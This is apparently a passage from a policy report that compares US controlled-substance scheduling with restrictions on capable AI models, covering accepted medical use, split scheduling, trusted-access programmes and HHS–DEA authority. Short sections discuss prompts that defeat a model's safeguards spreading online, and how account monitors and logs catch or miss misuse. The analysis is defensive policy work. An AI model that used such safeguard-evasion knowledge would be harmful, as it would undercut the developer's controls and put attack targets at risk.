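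Kaplan's more serious objection is that loss doesn't measure the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. Receptor tests have a similar weakness when scientists measure only how tightly a drug attaches. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, attaches to the opioid receptor at least as tightly as morphine, so a schedule based on tightness alone would rank it as no safer than morphine.

Kaplan expects that if a limit on loss kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading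 companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the estimate comes from a period when developers could still improve both stages of training.

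## Accepted medical use, and whether benefit should count for models

Benchmarks, cyber ranges and perplexity measure what a model can do, but not what people would lose if it were unavailable. The CSA makes officials consider benefit in one narrow form, by requiring them to decide whether a drug has a "currently accepted medical use". The DEA has long maintained that a controlled drug without one must go in Schedule I. Congress did not define the phrase, and the choice of definition determines whether marijuana can leave Schedule I.

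### From FDA approval to a five-part test

The DEA at first equated accepted medical use with FDA approval, so it put MDMA in Schedule I in the mid-1980s, although some psychiatrists were using it in therapy. Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist who wanted to study the drug, sued, and a federal appeals court rejected the DEA's definition in *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987).

Kreit explains that the court objected mainly because a drug can lack approval for reasons unrelated to medicine. An application might omit patent information or propose a misleading label. If nobody can patent the drug, companies may have no commercial reason to apply. The court did not supply its own definition, and the DEA put MDMA back in Schedule I in 1988.

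In 1989 the DEA refused to reschedule marijuana, this time using an eight-part test. The drug had to be generally available, standard reference works had to recognise its use, and a substantial share of doctors had to use it. In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. DEA* (1991), another appeals court held that a Schedule I drug could not logically meet these three requirements, since one purpose of Schedule I is to stop doctors getting such drugs easily. The DEA dropped them, and in 1992 it settled on a test with five requirements, all of which a drug without FDA approval must meet:

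1. its chemical make-up is known and reproducible;
2. researchers have studied its safety well enough;
3. well-controlled studies have proved that it works;
4. qualified experts accept it;
5. the scientific evidence is widely available.

The DEA applied the new test in the same order and concluded that marijuana had to stay in Schedule I. The appeals court upheld the decision in 1994. It did not have to decide whether the test was the best reading of the CSA, because under the *Chevron* doctrine, which then applied, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute it administered.

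Mikos explains in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling* that the third requirement means randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison treatment. The DEA did not accept doctors' experience as a substitute for these trials. It argued that Congress had spent decades replacing anecdote and local opinion with controlled research, and that the CSA continued this policy. The concern is reasonable, since doctors and patients have often believed in treatments that later trials showed to be useless.

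### The two-part test of 2023

HHS had applied the DEA's test in its earlier reviews, but in 2023 it used a different, two-part test for marijuana. Under Part 1, officials look for widespread experience with a drug among licensed practitioners in state-authorised programmes. Under Part 2, they look for "some credible scientific support" for at least one of the uses that pass Part 1. The table shows how marijuana does on both tests.

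| Test | Requirement | Evidence on marijuana | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEA | Known and reproducible chemistry | Varies widely from strain to strain | Fails |
| DEA | Adequate safety studies | No proven treatment to weigh the risks against | Fails |
| DEA | Controlled studies of efficacy | Hundreds of studies, none of which met the standard | Fails |
| DEA | Acceptance by qualified experts | No consensus, according to the DEA | Fails |
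| DEA | Widely available evidence | Too little data for experts to scrutinise, according to the DEA | Fails |
| HHS, Part 1 | Widespread experience under state programmes | 38 states; over 30,000 authorised practitioners; over six million patients | Passes |
| HHS, Part 2 | Some credible scientific support | Some support for treating pain, nausea and vomiting, and loss of appetite caused by illness | Passes |

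The science had not changed much since the DEA's previous refusal in 2016. Mikos points out that HHS still could not find one trial that met the DEA's standard and rated much of the evidence as "low to moderate quality". HHS found widespread use for at least 15 conditions, examined the seven it thought had the best evidence, and found enough support for three. That was sufficient because a drug needs only one accepted use.

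The DEA appears to have objected. The Attorney General referred the question to the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind federal agencies. In the Justice Department's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), the office called the DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow" and held that a drug can qualify by passing either test. It reasoned that in 1970 "accepted" meant widely used or generally approved, so officials should consider what doctors do and what state regulators allow. It also noted that elsewhere in the CSA, Congress referred explicitly to the FDA's statute when it wanted to rely on it.

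The DEA's main concern was that HHS gave too much weight to state decisions, which the DEA considered less rigorous than federal ones. Mikos adds that voters and legislators, not medical boards, legalised medical marijuana. This seems a fair criticism of treating 38 state laws as evidence of medical opinion. The number of practitioners taking part in state programmes is better evidence, though it also depends on where the law allows them to take part.

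Kreit also finds support for the lenient reading in the drafting of the CSA. The bill the Senate passed in January 1970 would have required a "well documented and approved medical use" for Schedule III drugs. In April, an official in the Nixon administration proposed replacing "well documented and approved" with "currently accepted", and the House bill made the change. Kreit infers that Congress did not mean to require FDA approval. But nobody recorded a reason for the change, and the official had listed it among edits that were mostly "of a technical nature", so it may not have reflected a decision about policy.

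Opponents of rescheduling, including Nebraska, Idaho, Indiana and the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana, challenged the two-part test at a DEA hearing in June and July 2026 on a proposal to move marijuana as a whole to Schedule III. They argued that the right test was the five-part one, which the DEA had used for three decades but now argued was too narrow. DEA's *Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (2026) replies that the Office of Legal Counsel has already rejected the opponents' argument. The DEA's lawyer also told the judge that the hearing could not consider whether the two-part test was lawful, according to Cannabis Business Times' *DEA Comes Out Swinging in Cannabis Rescheduling Hearing*.

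One of the DEA's own pharmacologists, Luli Akinfiresoye, testified under subpoena as an expert witness for Smart Approaches to Marijuana. Lange, a trade journalist, reports that some lawyers considered this testimony on medical use potentially the most damaging to the proposal. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that the parties had filed their final briefs by early November and that the judge had not yet ruled.

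The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds the DEA but not the courts. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges who review the outcome will have to decide for themselves what "accepted" means. Kreit expects them to reject the five-part test in favor of a less demanding one.

### The research trap

The DEA's test can keep a drug in Schedule I because nobody has run the right trials, and Schedule I makes those trials harder to run. The court in *Grinspoon* noted that researchers needed FDA approval and a special DEA registration, and faced stricter security and reporting rules than for other drugs. It also noted that they had trouble recruiting volunteers and persuading university ethics boards to approve their studies. Trials are slow even without these obstacles. Mikos cites a median of 5.5 years to complete one.

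Schedule I contains more than 150 drugs, and Mikos counts only six that have left it after FDA approval. The latest was Epidiolex, a cannabidiol medicine for severe childhood epilepsy that the FDA approved in 2018. Often only one product leaves Schedule I. In 1986 the DEA moved dronabinol, a synthetic form of THC, to Schedule II, but only when dissolved in sesame oil inside a soft gelatin capsule, and THC itself stayed in Schedule I. By contrast, Congress put cocaine in Schedule II and phenobarbital in Schedule IV before the FDA approved them for particular uses, in 2017 and 2022.

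These figures probably overstate the effect of Schedule I, because many of the drugs in it would never have become medicines. Determined sponsors can also complete trials. The maker of Epidiolex did, partly at European sites. The sponsors of MDMA therapy finished two late-stage trials, although the FDA declined to approve the treatment in 2024 and asked for another trial. The trap is likely to be worst for drugs that nobody can patent, because no company expects to earn back the cost of the trials.

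HHS's test is also hard to pass, because doctors can't build up widespread experience with a drug until many states legalise its medical use. Medical marijuana took 26 years to spread from the first state, California, to the thirty-eighth, Mississippi. Less than a quarter of Americans support legalising psychedelics such as psilocybin, compared with 90% for medical marijuana. Doctors and suppliers also risk federal penalties, and LSD is much harder to make at home than marijuana is to grow. Mikos doubts that any other Schedule I drug will pass soon and suspects that HHS designed the test for marijuana alone. The DEA's brief, however, cites testimony that officials have since used the test in other rescheduling cases.

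Part 1 also looks a lot like the widespread-use requirement that the court struck down in 1991. But the old requirement blocked the only route for unapproved drugs, while a drug that fails HHS's test can still qualify through trials.

Congress has recently eased the research rules twice. A 2022 law gave the DEA 60 days to act on a complete application to study marijuana. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025, which permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, also simplified research on all Schedule I drugs. Scientists who already have a DEA registration for Schedule I or II research can now start many federally funded or FDA-authorised studies 30 days after notifying the DEA. The Justice Department (2026) also presented its April order on medical marijuana as a way to strengthen research. These changes reduce paperwork and delay, but they do not pay for trials or lower the standard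 of proof.

### Whether a drug without accepted use must go in Schedule I

The trap matters so much because the DEA's rule is that a controlled drug with no accepted medical use belongs in Schedule I, however mild it is. The DEA argues that Congress must have wanted all such drugs there, since Schedule I is the only schedule in the CSA for drugs without an accepted use.

Mikos thinks this reasoning proves too much, because eight of the 15 findings that the CSA lists for its five schedules appear under only one schedule. "Moderate or low physical dependence or high psychological dependence", for example, appears only under Schedule III. By the DEA's logic, any drug with that profile would have to go in Schedule III, even if it had no accepted use. The CSA also forbids officials to place a drug in a schedule without making the findings required for it, and Schedule I requires a high potential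 for abuse as well as no accepted use.

The rule would also distort the comparisons between schedules. A drug in Schedule III must have less potential for abuse than the drugs in Schedule I. If the DEA put a very mild drug in Schedule I merely because doctors did not use it, hardly any other drug could meet that requirement.

Mikos illustrates the practical harm of the DEA's rule with an imaginary drug, Queasiless. One good trial shows that it relieves nausea in chemotherapy patients whom other medicines don't help, but nobody will pay for a second. Under the rule, possessing Queasiless would be a crime even if it had little potential for abuse. A yes-or-no finding on accepted medical use leaves out how serious the illness is, whether patients have alternatives and how much harm the drug does.

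The case law is mixed. In *NORML v. DEA* (1977), an appeals court criticised the rule and called medical use "by no means the most important" factor. In 2013, the same court repeated the DEA's position without explanation. The DEA also has some support from 1970, when the director of its predecessor told a Senate committee that drugs with no recognised medical use would go in Schedule I regardless of their danger.

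Mikos makes the stronger argument about Schedule I, but reading the text strictly creates another problem. Schedules II to V all require an accepted medical use, so a drug with low potential for abuse and no accepted medical use fits no schedule. A court would have to leave it uncontrolled or let officials weigh the findings against each other, which the text does not clearly allow. The DEA's rule at least assigns every controlled drug to a schedule.

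### Benefit in current AI triggers

The main capability triggers for AI have no equivalent of accepted medical use. The state laws use compute and revenue as triggers, the EU's Annex XIII criteria do not include a model's benefits, and Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities.

The EU counts benefit when it regulates uses. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the European Commission must consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits before adding a use to the high-risk list. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to counting benefit for models. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts often judge whether a risk is reasonable partly by the burden of avoiding it, so a developer could have argued that withholding the model would do more harm than good.

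Leaving benefit out of the trigger does little harm as long as the trigger leads mainly to testing and paperwork, because the developer of a useful model can meet those duties and still release it to users. It would do much more harm if the trigger kept models off the market.

### Skills that serve defenders and attackers

A security engineer who uses a model to check a hospital's software needs it to read the code, spot a mistake and write a small attack that proves the mistake matters, and a criminal needs it to do the same.

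Suppose a freely available model can find 90 of the 100 flaws in a program used by a hospital, and a stronger model can find those 90 and five more. The stronger model's extra benefit and extra danger come from the same five flaws. If the hospital gets the stronger model first, it can repair those flaws before criminals find them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the result depends on whether the hospital or the criminals act faster.

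In a case like this, finding that the model has an accepted use would not help much, because the order in which people get access matters more. For example, the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 lets trusted partners strengthen critical infrastructure before a wider release.

Some cyber skills are easier to separate. Professional testers sometimes need to evade detection to check whether a company's security team notices an intrusion, but far more defenders need help finding flaws than evading detection. Officials could weigh the benefit of each skill separately and expect developers to restrict evasion more tightly than finding flaws. This would work only if a developer could suppress one skill without damaging the other.

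### Researchers' access to restricted models

Safety researchers need access to dangerous models to study their dangers, and many already depend on the developer's permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies' terms of service discourage independent testing, because attempts to break a model's safeguards can look like misuse and researchers fear losing their accounts.

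A law that limited the most capable models to approved users could make this worse. A university group that studies whether models deceive people might not qualify as a trusted partner under criteria like those in the executive order, because it does not protect infrastructure such as a power grid. If officials then wanted independent evidence that a model's safeguards worked before they eased the restrictions, the restrictions would hinder the research needed to ease them, much as Schedule I does.

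The trap would differ for AI because a developer already has the model and can keep testing it, so research would not stop. But most of the evidence would come from the company that stood to profit from a release. Outsiders could study weaker models with published weights, although they might miss behaviour that appears only in stronger ones. The EU Act exempts models that developers make solely for scientific research, which does not help outsiders who want to examine a commercial product.

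The HALT Fentanyl Act suggests a partial remedy. A law restricting models could let researchers register once and then start each new study after a short notice period. It would also have to require developers to give researchers access, because they could not get the model from another supplier as drug researchers can.

### For and against a benefit finding

The case for considering benefit is strongest for the most capable models. The same general abilities often make a model both useful and dangerous, so a rule that counted only danger would tend to put the most useful models in the strictest class. Surgeons can use fentanyl because of the CSA's benefit finding. A similar finding for AI would also require officials to state publicly what people would lose under a restriction.

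Accepted use separates fentanyl from heroin, but it may not separate one general-purpose model from another, because any of them can draft a letter or translate a recipe and so has some accepted use. Any popular chatbot would probably pass a test as lenient as HHS's. No model might pass a test as strict as the DEA's, because developers keep changing their models and the same prompt can produce different answers, which fits poorly with the DEA's "known and reproducible" requirement.

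A more useful finding would compare a model with the best available model that is weaker and less dangerous. Writing letters and recipes would not count as a benefit, since the weaker model can do that too, but detecting flaws that it misses would. Evaluators could measure the difference with an uplift study of a beneficial task, but the result would change whenever the weaker models improved.

Even a good estimate of total benefit would leave out who gains and who loses. A patient who takes oxycodone gets the pain relief and bears much of the risk, so a doctor can weigh one against the other. With a model that can hack, the company that uses it to repair software gains, while the risk falls partly on people whose records a criminal steals from another organization, and no user can accept that risk for them.

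Benefit therefore seems more relevant to choosing controls than to deciding which models to cover. A very capable model is worth protecting from theft no matter how useful it is. But before officials keep such a model from hospitals, they should have to estimate how many flaws the hospitals would have found and repaired with it.

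## One substance under several sets of rules

US drug law puts some substances in two or more schedules, depending on which product contains them or who supplies them. Similarly, AI companies have started to offer one version of a model to the public and another to approved customers.

### GHB, THC and cannabidiol

GHB is a sedative that the body also makes in small amounts. Shops sold it to bodybuilders in the 1980s, and in the 1990s police linked it to overdoses and sexual assaults. Meanwhile, researchers were testing it on people with narcolepsy, some of whom suddenly lose control of their muscles when they laugh. In 2000 Congress directed the Attorney General to put GHB in Schedule I and any FDA-approved product containing it in Schedule III. The FDA approved the first such product, Xyrem, in 2002.

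Xyrem's controls are stricter than its schedule suggests. Trafficking in it carries the same penalties as trafficking in street GHB. The FDA also required restricted distribution. For years a single pharmacy supplied every patient in the country, and both the patient and the doctor had to enroll first.

THC is in three schedules. The DEA moved Marinol, a capsule of synthetic THC in sesame oil, from Schedule II to Schedule III in 1999. Syndros, a liquid with the same active ingredient, is in Schedule II, and synthetic THC outside an approved product is still in Schedule I.

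Cannabidiol has no obvious potential for abuse, but the DEA believed that a treaty required some control. In 2018 it put FDA-approved cannabidiol medicines with no more than 0.1% THC, including Epidiolex, in Schedule V. It stopped controlling Epidiolex in 2020, after Congress legalised hemp.

| Molecule | Form | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| GHB | Street drug or bulk chemical | I |
| GHB | Xyrem | III |
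| THC | Synthetic, outside an approved product | I |
| THC | Syndros (liquid) | II |
| THC | Marinol (capsule) | III |
| THC | From the plant, under a state medical licence | III since April 2026 |
| Cannabidiol | Epidiolex | V in 2018, none since 2020 |

These splits have some basis in pharmacology. A capsule of THC in oil takes effect slowly and is awkward to smoke. But the boundaries also depend on which products companies chose to submit to the FDA. A university chemist who made the same THC that Marinol contains would have a Schedule I drug.

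### The April 2026 order

In April 2026, Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, signed an order that moved marijuana, its extracts and THC from the plant to Schedule III if they are in an FDA-approved product or subject to a state medical marijuana licence. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, including marijuana for recreational sale in the two dozen states that allow it. A chemist can identify a capsule of Marinol, but no chemical test can show who holds a licence, which partly determines marijuana's schedule under the order. Blanche used a power to schedule drugs under treaties and left marijuana as a whole to a separate hearing. The order did not change the status of hemp.

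The law firm Dickinson Wright's *DEA Final Order Creates Federal Pathway for Medical Marijuana* points out that the order does not identify a chemically distinct kind of "medical marijuana". Two cuttings from one plant can therefore fall in different schedules if a medical grower raises one and a recreational grower raises the other.

| | FDA-approved product | State-licensed medical marijuana | Other marijuana |
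|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | III | III | I |
| How a patient gets it | A prescription, or directly from a registered practitioner | A certification that meets state law | No lawful federal route outside research |
| Security | Federal rules | State rules | Federal Schedule I rules |
| Labels | Federal rules | State rules plus a federal warning | Federal Schedule I rules |

The order relies heavily on the 40 states with medical marijuana programmes. A state licence is conclusive proof that the holder may operate under state law, and the DEA must register the holder unless that would be inconsistent with the public interest or the treaty. If the state suspends the licence, the federal registration stops too. The DEA must accept the state's own records and forms as far as possible. Registered researchers may also obtain marijuana from registered state licensees.

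The DEA buys each registered grower's harvest at a nominal price the grower sets, then sells it back at that price plus a fee. It does this only because the treaty requires a government agency to buy the crop. Until the sale is complete, the grower must store the crop somewhere the DEA can enter.

Businesses had a strong financial reason to want Schedule III, because federal tax law denies ordinary deductions, such as rent and advertising, to anyone who traffics in Schedule I or II drugs. But registration doesn't make a business fully lawful. *Partial Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026), from the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, cites the Congressional Research Service as noting that the order does not address the FDA's governing statute. The FDA has not approved the products that state dispensaries sell. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*,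 expects the FDA to keep declining to act against them.

### Registrations, rejections and lawsuits

The DEA issued its first registrations on 30 October, to more than 900 dispensaries in Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, South Dakota, Texas, Virginia and West Virginia. Nearly 7,000 other businesses had applied, according to Johnson's *DEA approvals could bring big tax benefits for medical marijuana businesses* (2026). All the registered dispensaries sold only medical marijuana, according to the advocacy group NORML's *DOJ Issues Registrations for State Medical Cannabis Dispensaries* (2026).

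Many other states let one company serve both patients and recreational customers. *DEA Refuses To Approve Marijuana Businesses* (Angell, 2026) reports that the DEA was rejecting applicants in such states, and cites an order it sent to a Minnesota business. By 11 November it had rejected applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C., according to *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections* (Angell, 2026). The DEA therefore seems to be judging each state's system as well as each applicant's conduct.

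The DEA's worry about merged markets is understandable, because a shop that sells identical jars of cannabis to patients and to everyone else can move stock between the two markets by changing a label. California's Department of Cannabis Control has begun to take requests from businesses that want to change or separate their medical licences, according to its *Federal rescheduling resources*.

Separating the DEA-registered market from the state-only market may leave both too small. Under the order, registered growers supply registered distributors, which supply registered dispensaries, so a dispensary can't rely indefinitely on suppliers that the DEA has rejected. Roberts (2026) reports in *First DEA medical marijuana registrations issued* that the DEA gave registrants and applicants until 29 November to "establish compliant supply chains". In *DEA's Approach To Marijuana Rescheduling Is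 Creating Deep Uncertainty*, Schauer (2026) warned on behalf of an association of state regulators that many states would have too few businesses to sustain either market.

People on both sides of the marijuana debate have gone to court. In their *Petition for Review* (2026), Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana asked a federal appeals court on 22 May to vacate the whole order. They argue that the department followed improper procedures and that the order conflicts with the CSA and the treaty. Marijuana businesses have sued over the restrictions the DEA has since added. A Pennsylvania company filed the third such lawsuit on 23 November (Angell, *DEA's Medical Marijuana Business Restrictions Under Rescheduling*, 2026). Three Republican-led states then filed a brief supporting the businesses (Angell, *GOP-Led States Take Marijuana Businesses' Side In Legal Challenge*, 2026).

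On 3 December, while those cases were still in progress, Ohio's marijuana trade association advised businesses to withdraw their applications for federal registration (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Businesses Should Withdraw Applications For Federal Registration Due To DEA Rules*). The industry had wanted federal recognition for decades, but one of its own associations was now warning that the conditions might not be worth accepting.

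### What keeps the versions apart

Since a laboratory can't tell medical marijuana from recreational marijuana, officials have to rely on records. The basic check in any controlled-drug business is arithmetic:

expected stock = opening stock + received − dispensed − destroyed

Suppose a pharmacy starts the year with 1,000 tablets, receives 5,000, dispenses 4,700 and destroys none. It should have 1,300 left. If an inspector counts 1,100, someone has to explain the missing 200. Because both parties to a wholesale transfer are registered, the inspector can also compare the pharmacy's records with its supplier's.

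Registration also lets the DEA question a business before it joins the chain. *DEA Has A List Of Questions For Marijuana Businesses* (Angell, 2026) describes a list of 26 questions for marijuana applicants, which covered their suppliers, products and whether they planned to order from other states. The application form asks whether anyone involved has previously handled a controlled substance without DEA registration (Mondaq's *DEA Application Portal for Expedited Registration of Medical Marijuana Dispensaries*). Almost any experienced marijuana business would have to answer yes, because until 2026 the DEA did not register state dispensaries.

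Production quotas limit how much of a drug can leak from the whole supply chain. A prescription limits how much can leak through one patient, because it must state the drug's strength and quantity. A certification for state-licensed marijuana must identify the patient and the practitioner, but the federal order does not require it to state a quantity. Some states set their own limits.

None of these controls extends to what patients do with the drug at home. In US surveys, about half of the people who misuse prescription painkillers say they last got them from a friend or relative.

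### Off-label prescribing

Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated that about a fifth of US prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. The practice is lawful because the FDA regulates products and mostly leaves medical judgement to doctors. Off-label use helps patients with rare diseases, for whom nobody may ever run a large trial. For a controlled drug, the purpose still has to be medically legitimate, but it doesn't have to be on the label.

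Manufacturers have less freedom. The company that first sold Xyrem pleaded guilty in 2007 to promoting it for unapproved uses. Prosecutors also won a conviction against one of its sales representatives, Alfred Caronia, who had recommended it for conditions such as fibromyalgia to a doctor secretly working with investigators. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012 on free-speech grounds, and that ruling makes the line between informing doctors and marketing to them harder to enforce.

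Off-label use is probably medicine's closest parallel to ordinary use of a general-purpose model, because in both cases the maker can't list in advance everything the product is good for. Drug law allows off-label use because a trained person examines the patient and is responsible for the decision, whereas a chatbot's users decide for themselves how to use it.

### How the channel failed with opioids

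Doctors' judgement turned out to be easier to influence than lawmakers assumed. Purdue launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in 1996. It was in Schedule II, which carries the strictest controls on drugs that doctors can prescribe. The FDA approved a label with the claim that slow absorption was "believed to reduce the abuse liability". Purdue's sales staff told doctors that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted.

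The physician Art Van Zee documented Purdue's campaign to market OxyContin. Purdue bought data on individual doctors' prescribing to target those who already prescribed many opioids. It gave its sales staff large bonuses and paid for thousands of doctors, nurses and pharmacists to attend conferences. Sales of OxyContin rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. Purdue itself pleaded guilty in 2020 to further crimes, which included paying a medical-records company for software alerts that steered doctors towards opioids.

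Lawrence and Pozen describe an underlying "pharma problem" in drug law, where controls against diversion do little to restrain companies that profit when doctors prescribe more.

The other controls did not make up for this. The DEA set production quotas from estimates of medical need, and those estimates rose with prescriptions. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the oxycodone quota grew by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013. Officials and distributors also had records but often failed to act on them. The journalist Eric Eyre found that wholesalers had shipped nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people.

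Some doctors prescribed oxycodone readily because they sold the pills themselves. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 98 of the 100 US doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices in 2010 were in Florida. The state banned most such sales in 2011, and its death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by about half between 2010 and 2012. Police raids on clinics and a tablet that was harder to crush probably also contributed to the drop.

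### Open and restricted versions of a model

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer their models under more than one set of rules, somewhat as drug law treats GHB. Anthropic offers Claude Fable to the public with safeguards that block some dangerous requests. Vetted users can get Claude Mythos, which is the same or nearly the same model with fewer of those safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme allows security work that the ordinary safeguards would hinder. Individuals verify their identity to get access, and companies apply on behalf of their teams.

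No published source compares these programmes with split scheduling, but the reasoning is similar. With two versions, the developer can treat defenders and attackers differently without removing the skill that both want.

The safeguards also resemble Marinol's sesame oil, since both make the public version harder to misuse without removing the underlying capability or drug. The comparison fails if someone gets around these protections. A person who learns to extract THC from the capsules still has to buy them, whereas a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can spread online and work for thousands of people until the developer blocks it.

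### Who plays the doctor

A doctor confirms who the patient is, judges whether they need the drug, decides how much to prescribe, and sees them again before prescribing much more. A trusted-access programme is closer to registering a pharmacy than to writing a prescription, because the developer does most of the checking at the start and the approved user then mostly decides what to ask for.

Computer security already has something closer to a prescription. Before professional testers attack a client's network, they normally get written permission that specifies which systems they may attack, how and when. An AI developer could ask for this document before unlocking a model's riskiest skills and limit access to what it covers. The signer would have reason to be careful, because their own network would be at risk.

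This would not work for all good uses. Researchers who look for flaws in widely used free software often have no client, and the volunteers who maintain it may have no employer to vouch for them. In biology, a university's safety committee might approve a project, but an independent scientist may have no such committee.

Developers could also save a lot of work by relying on existing credentials, much as the April order relies on state licences. But the DEA's rejections suggest that even when a business satisfies the local licensing body, the authority above it may not trust the local system. Strict rules would hurt small organisations most, because a large bank can set up a separate, approved security team more easily than a rural hospital can.

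### What identity checks and logs can show

An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real person or that a company exists, but not what they intend. A thief may also later take over an honest employee's account. A developer can get better evidence by asking the user to prove control of the system they want to test, for example by placing a code on it. A criminal who had already broken into the system could do that too, but most criminals would fail.

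Logs record what a user asked and what the model answered. They can reveal a request to attack a network outside the agreed list, or a sudden jump in use, but not what the user did with the answer. A stock check, which works for tablets, can't detect a user passing the model's output to a criminal, because copying the output leaves nothing missing.

Even an accurate monitor would flag mostly honest people. Suppose 10 of 10,000 approved accounts belong to criminals and the rest to defenders, and the monitor flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of the defenders. It would flag 9 criminals and about 100 defenders, so about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to criminals. Someone would have to investigate each flagged account, as a distributor should when a pharmacy places an unusual order. Closing every flagged account automatically would shut out about 11 defenders for each criminal.

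Logging also creates a risk for honest users. A company that asks a model to search its unreleased software for flaws creates a list of ways to attack that software. Some business customers therefore want the developer to keep no records. A developer that agrees can still monitor requests as they arrive, but it will have little to examine after an attack.

### A gatekeeper paid by usage

A developer that vets its own customers has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from those it approves. If it charges by the amount of text a model processes, a customer who runs long searches for flaws brings in more money than one who asks a few questions. Florida's dispensing doctors had an extreme version of this conflict, because they sold the drugs they prescribed.

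The developer has some incentive to prevent a serious attack with its model, which could bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. These might cost it far more than it earned from the attacker. Purdue faced similar risks, but they did not stop it for many years. Its profits came immediately, and much of the harm fell on people who were not its customers.

The conflict can also make a developer too strict. A company that decides who gets the best security tools could favour large customers or keep its rivals waiting, and give safety as the reason. An outsider who hadn't seen the applications would struggle to tell whether the company refused them for commercial or safety reasons.

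Separating approval from sales would reduce both problems. An independent body could vet applicants for a flat fee, paid whether or not it approved them, and developers could sell the restricted version only to applicants it had approved. Auditors could check a sample of refusals as well as approvals. This would be slower than the current arrangement, and the body would need enough technical skill to judge unusual requests. Developers would still have an interest in selling more to customers who were already approved, which is closer to what went wrong with OxyContin.

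### Published weights

All these controls depend on the model staying on servers managed by its developer or a trusted partner. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody has to register and the developer receives no logs.

Marijuana is a closer match to this situation than oxycodone because people can grow it from seed without a factory. But a home grower needs space and several months for each crop, while someone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes to hours. Some control would remain over very large models, which few people can run on their own hardware. Companies that rent out chips could check customers who want to run one, but they would know less about the model's dangers than its developer does, and a customer could move to a host in another country.

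A restricted version therefore loses much of its purpose once a published model has the same skill. Until then, the restriction gives defenders time to repair their systems. Afterwards, requiring a hospital to prove its identity would delay the hospital but barely hinder attackers, who could download the published model.

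## Who classifies, and what happens when agencies disagree

AI developers have mostly decided who may use a restricted model, but in June 2026 the US government began making some of these decisions too. Congress divided similar decisions about drugs between two departments in 1970, and the departments still dispute who has the final say on the science.

### How HHS and the DEA share the decision

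The Nixon administration's first draft of the CSA gave the whole decision to the Attorney General, who only had to ask health officials for advice. The Senate passed a similar bill. Doctors and researchers then protested, including the American Psychiatric Association, which feared that a law enforcement department would end up regulating medical research (Marks, 2025, *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*). The House rewrote the provision, and its version became law.

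Under section 811(b), ordinary scheduling has four steps:

1. The DEA gathers data and asks HHS to evaluate the drug and recommend a schedule.
2. HHS assesses the drug's pharmacology, its risk to public health and its dependence liability, along with any scientific questions about how people abuse it. The FDA does much of this work.
3. HHS replies in writing. Its recommendations are "binding" on scientific and medical matters, and if it advises against controlling the drug at all, the DEA has to stop.
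4. If the evidence is strong enough, the DEA publishes a proposed rule, offers a hearing and makes the final decision.

In 2018, HHS used its power to stop the DEA from scheduling kratom, a plant that some people take for pain or in place of opioids. HHS warned that a ban might push these people towards heroin and increase fatal overdoses.

Marks argues that this separation of powers has collapsed, because HHS often defers to the DEA and the courts have let the DEA treat HHS's advice as optional. When the DEA put MDMA in Schedule I in the 1980s, HHS consulted no expert panel and "merely repeated" the DEA's conclusions, according to *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?*, The Regulatory Review's summary of Marks's article. The *Grinspoon* court rejected the DEA's definition of accepted medical use but treated HHS's failings as harmless.

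The Justice Department reads "binding" differently. In the 2024 opinion that approved HHS's two-part test, its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that HHS's scientific findings bind the DEA only until it publishes a proposed rule. After that, the DEA owes them "significant deference" and may not redo the science from scratch, but it can disagree. The office reasoned that hearing participants may submit scientific evidence and that the DEA must base its decision on the whole record, which it couldn't do if HHS's findings still bound it.

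The office also held that HHS's overall conclusion about accepted medical use never binds the DEA, because parts of it, such as counting the states that allow a drug, are not scientific.

It called the statute "unquestionably hard to parse" on the timing question, which seems fair. The history better supports Marks's reading. Members of the House said repeatedly in 1970 that health officials would make the scientific decisions. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), a case about assisted suicide, the Supreme Court also concluded that the CSA leaves medical judgements to HHS. But that reading makes it unclear what the DEA should do when an important new study turns up at a hearing. It could send the study to HHS, but the CSA doesn't provide for that.

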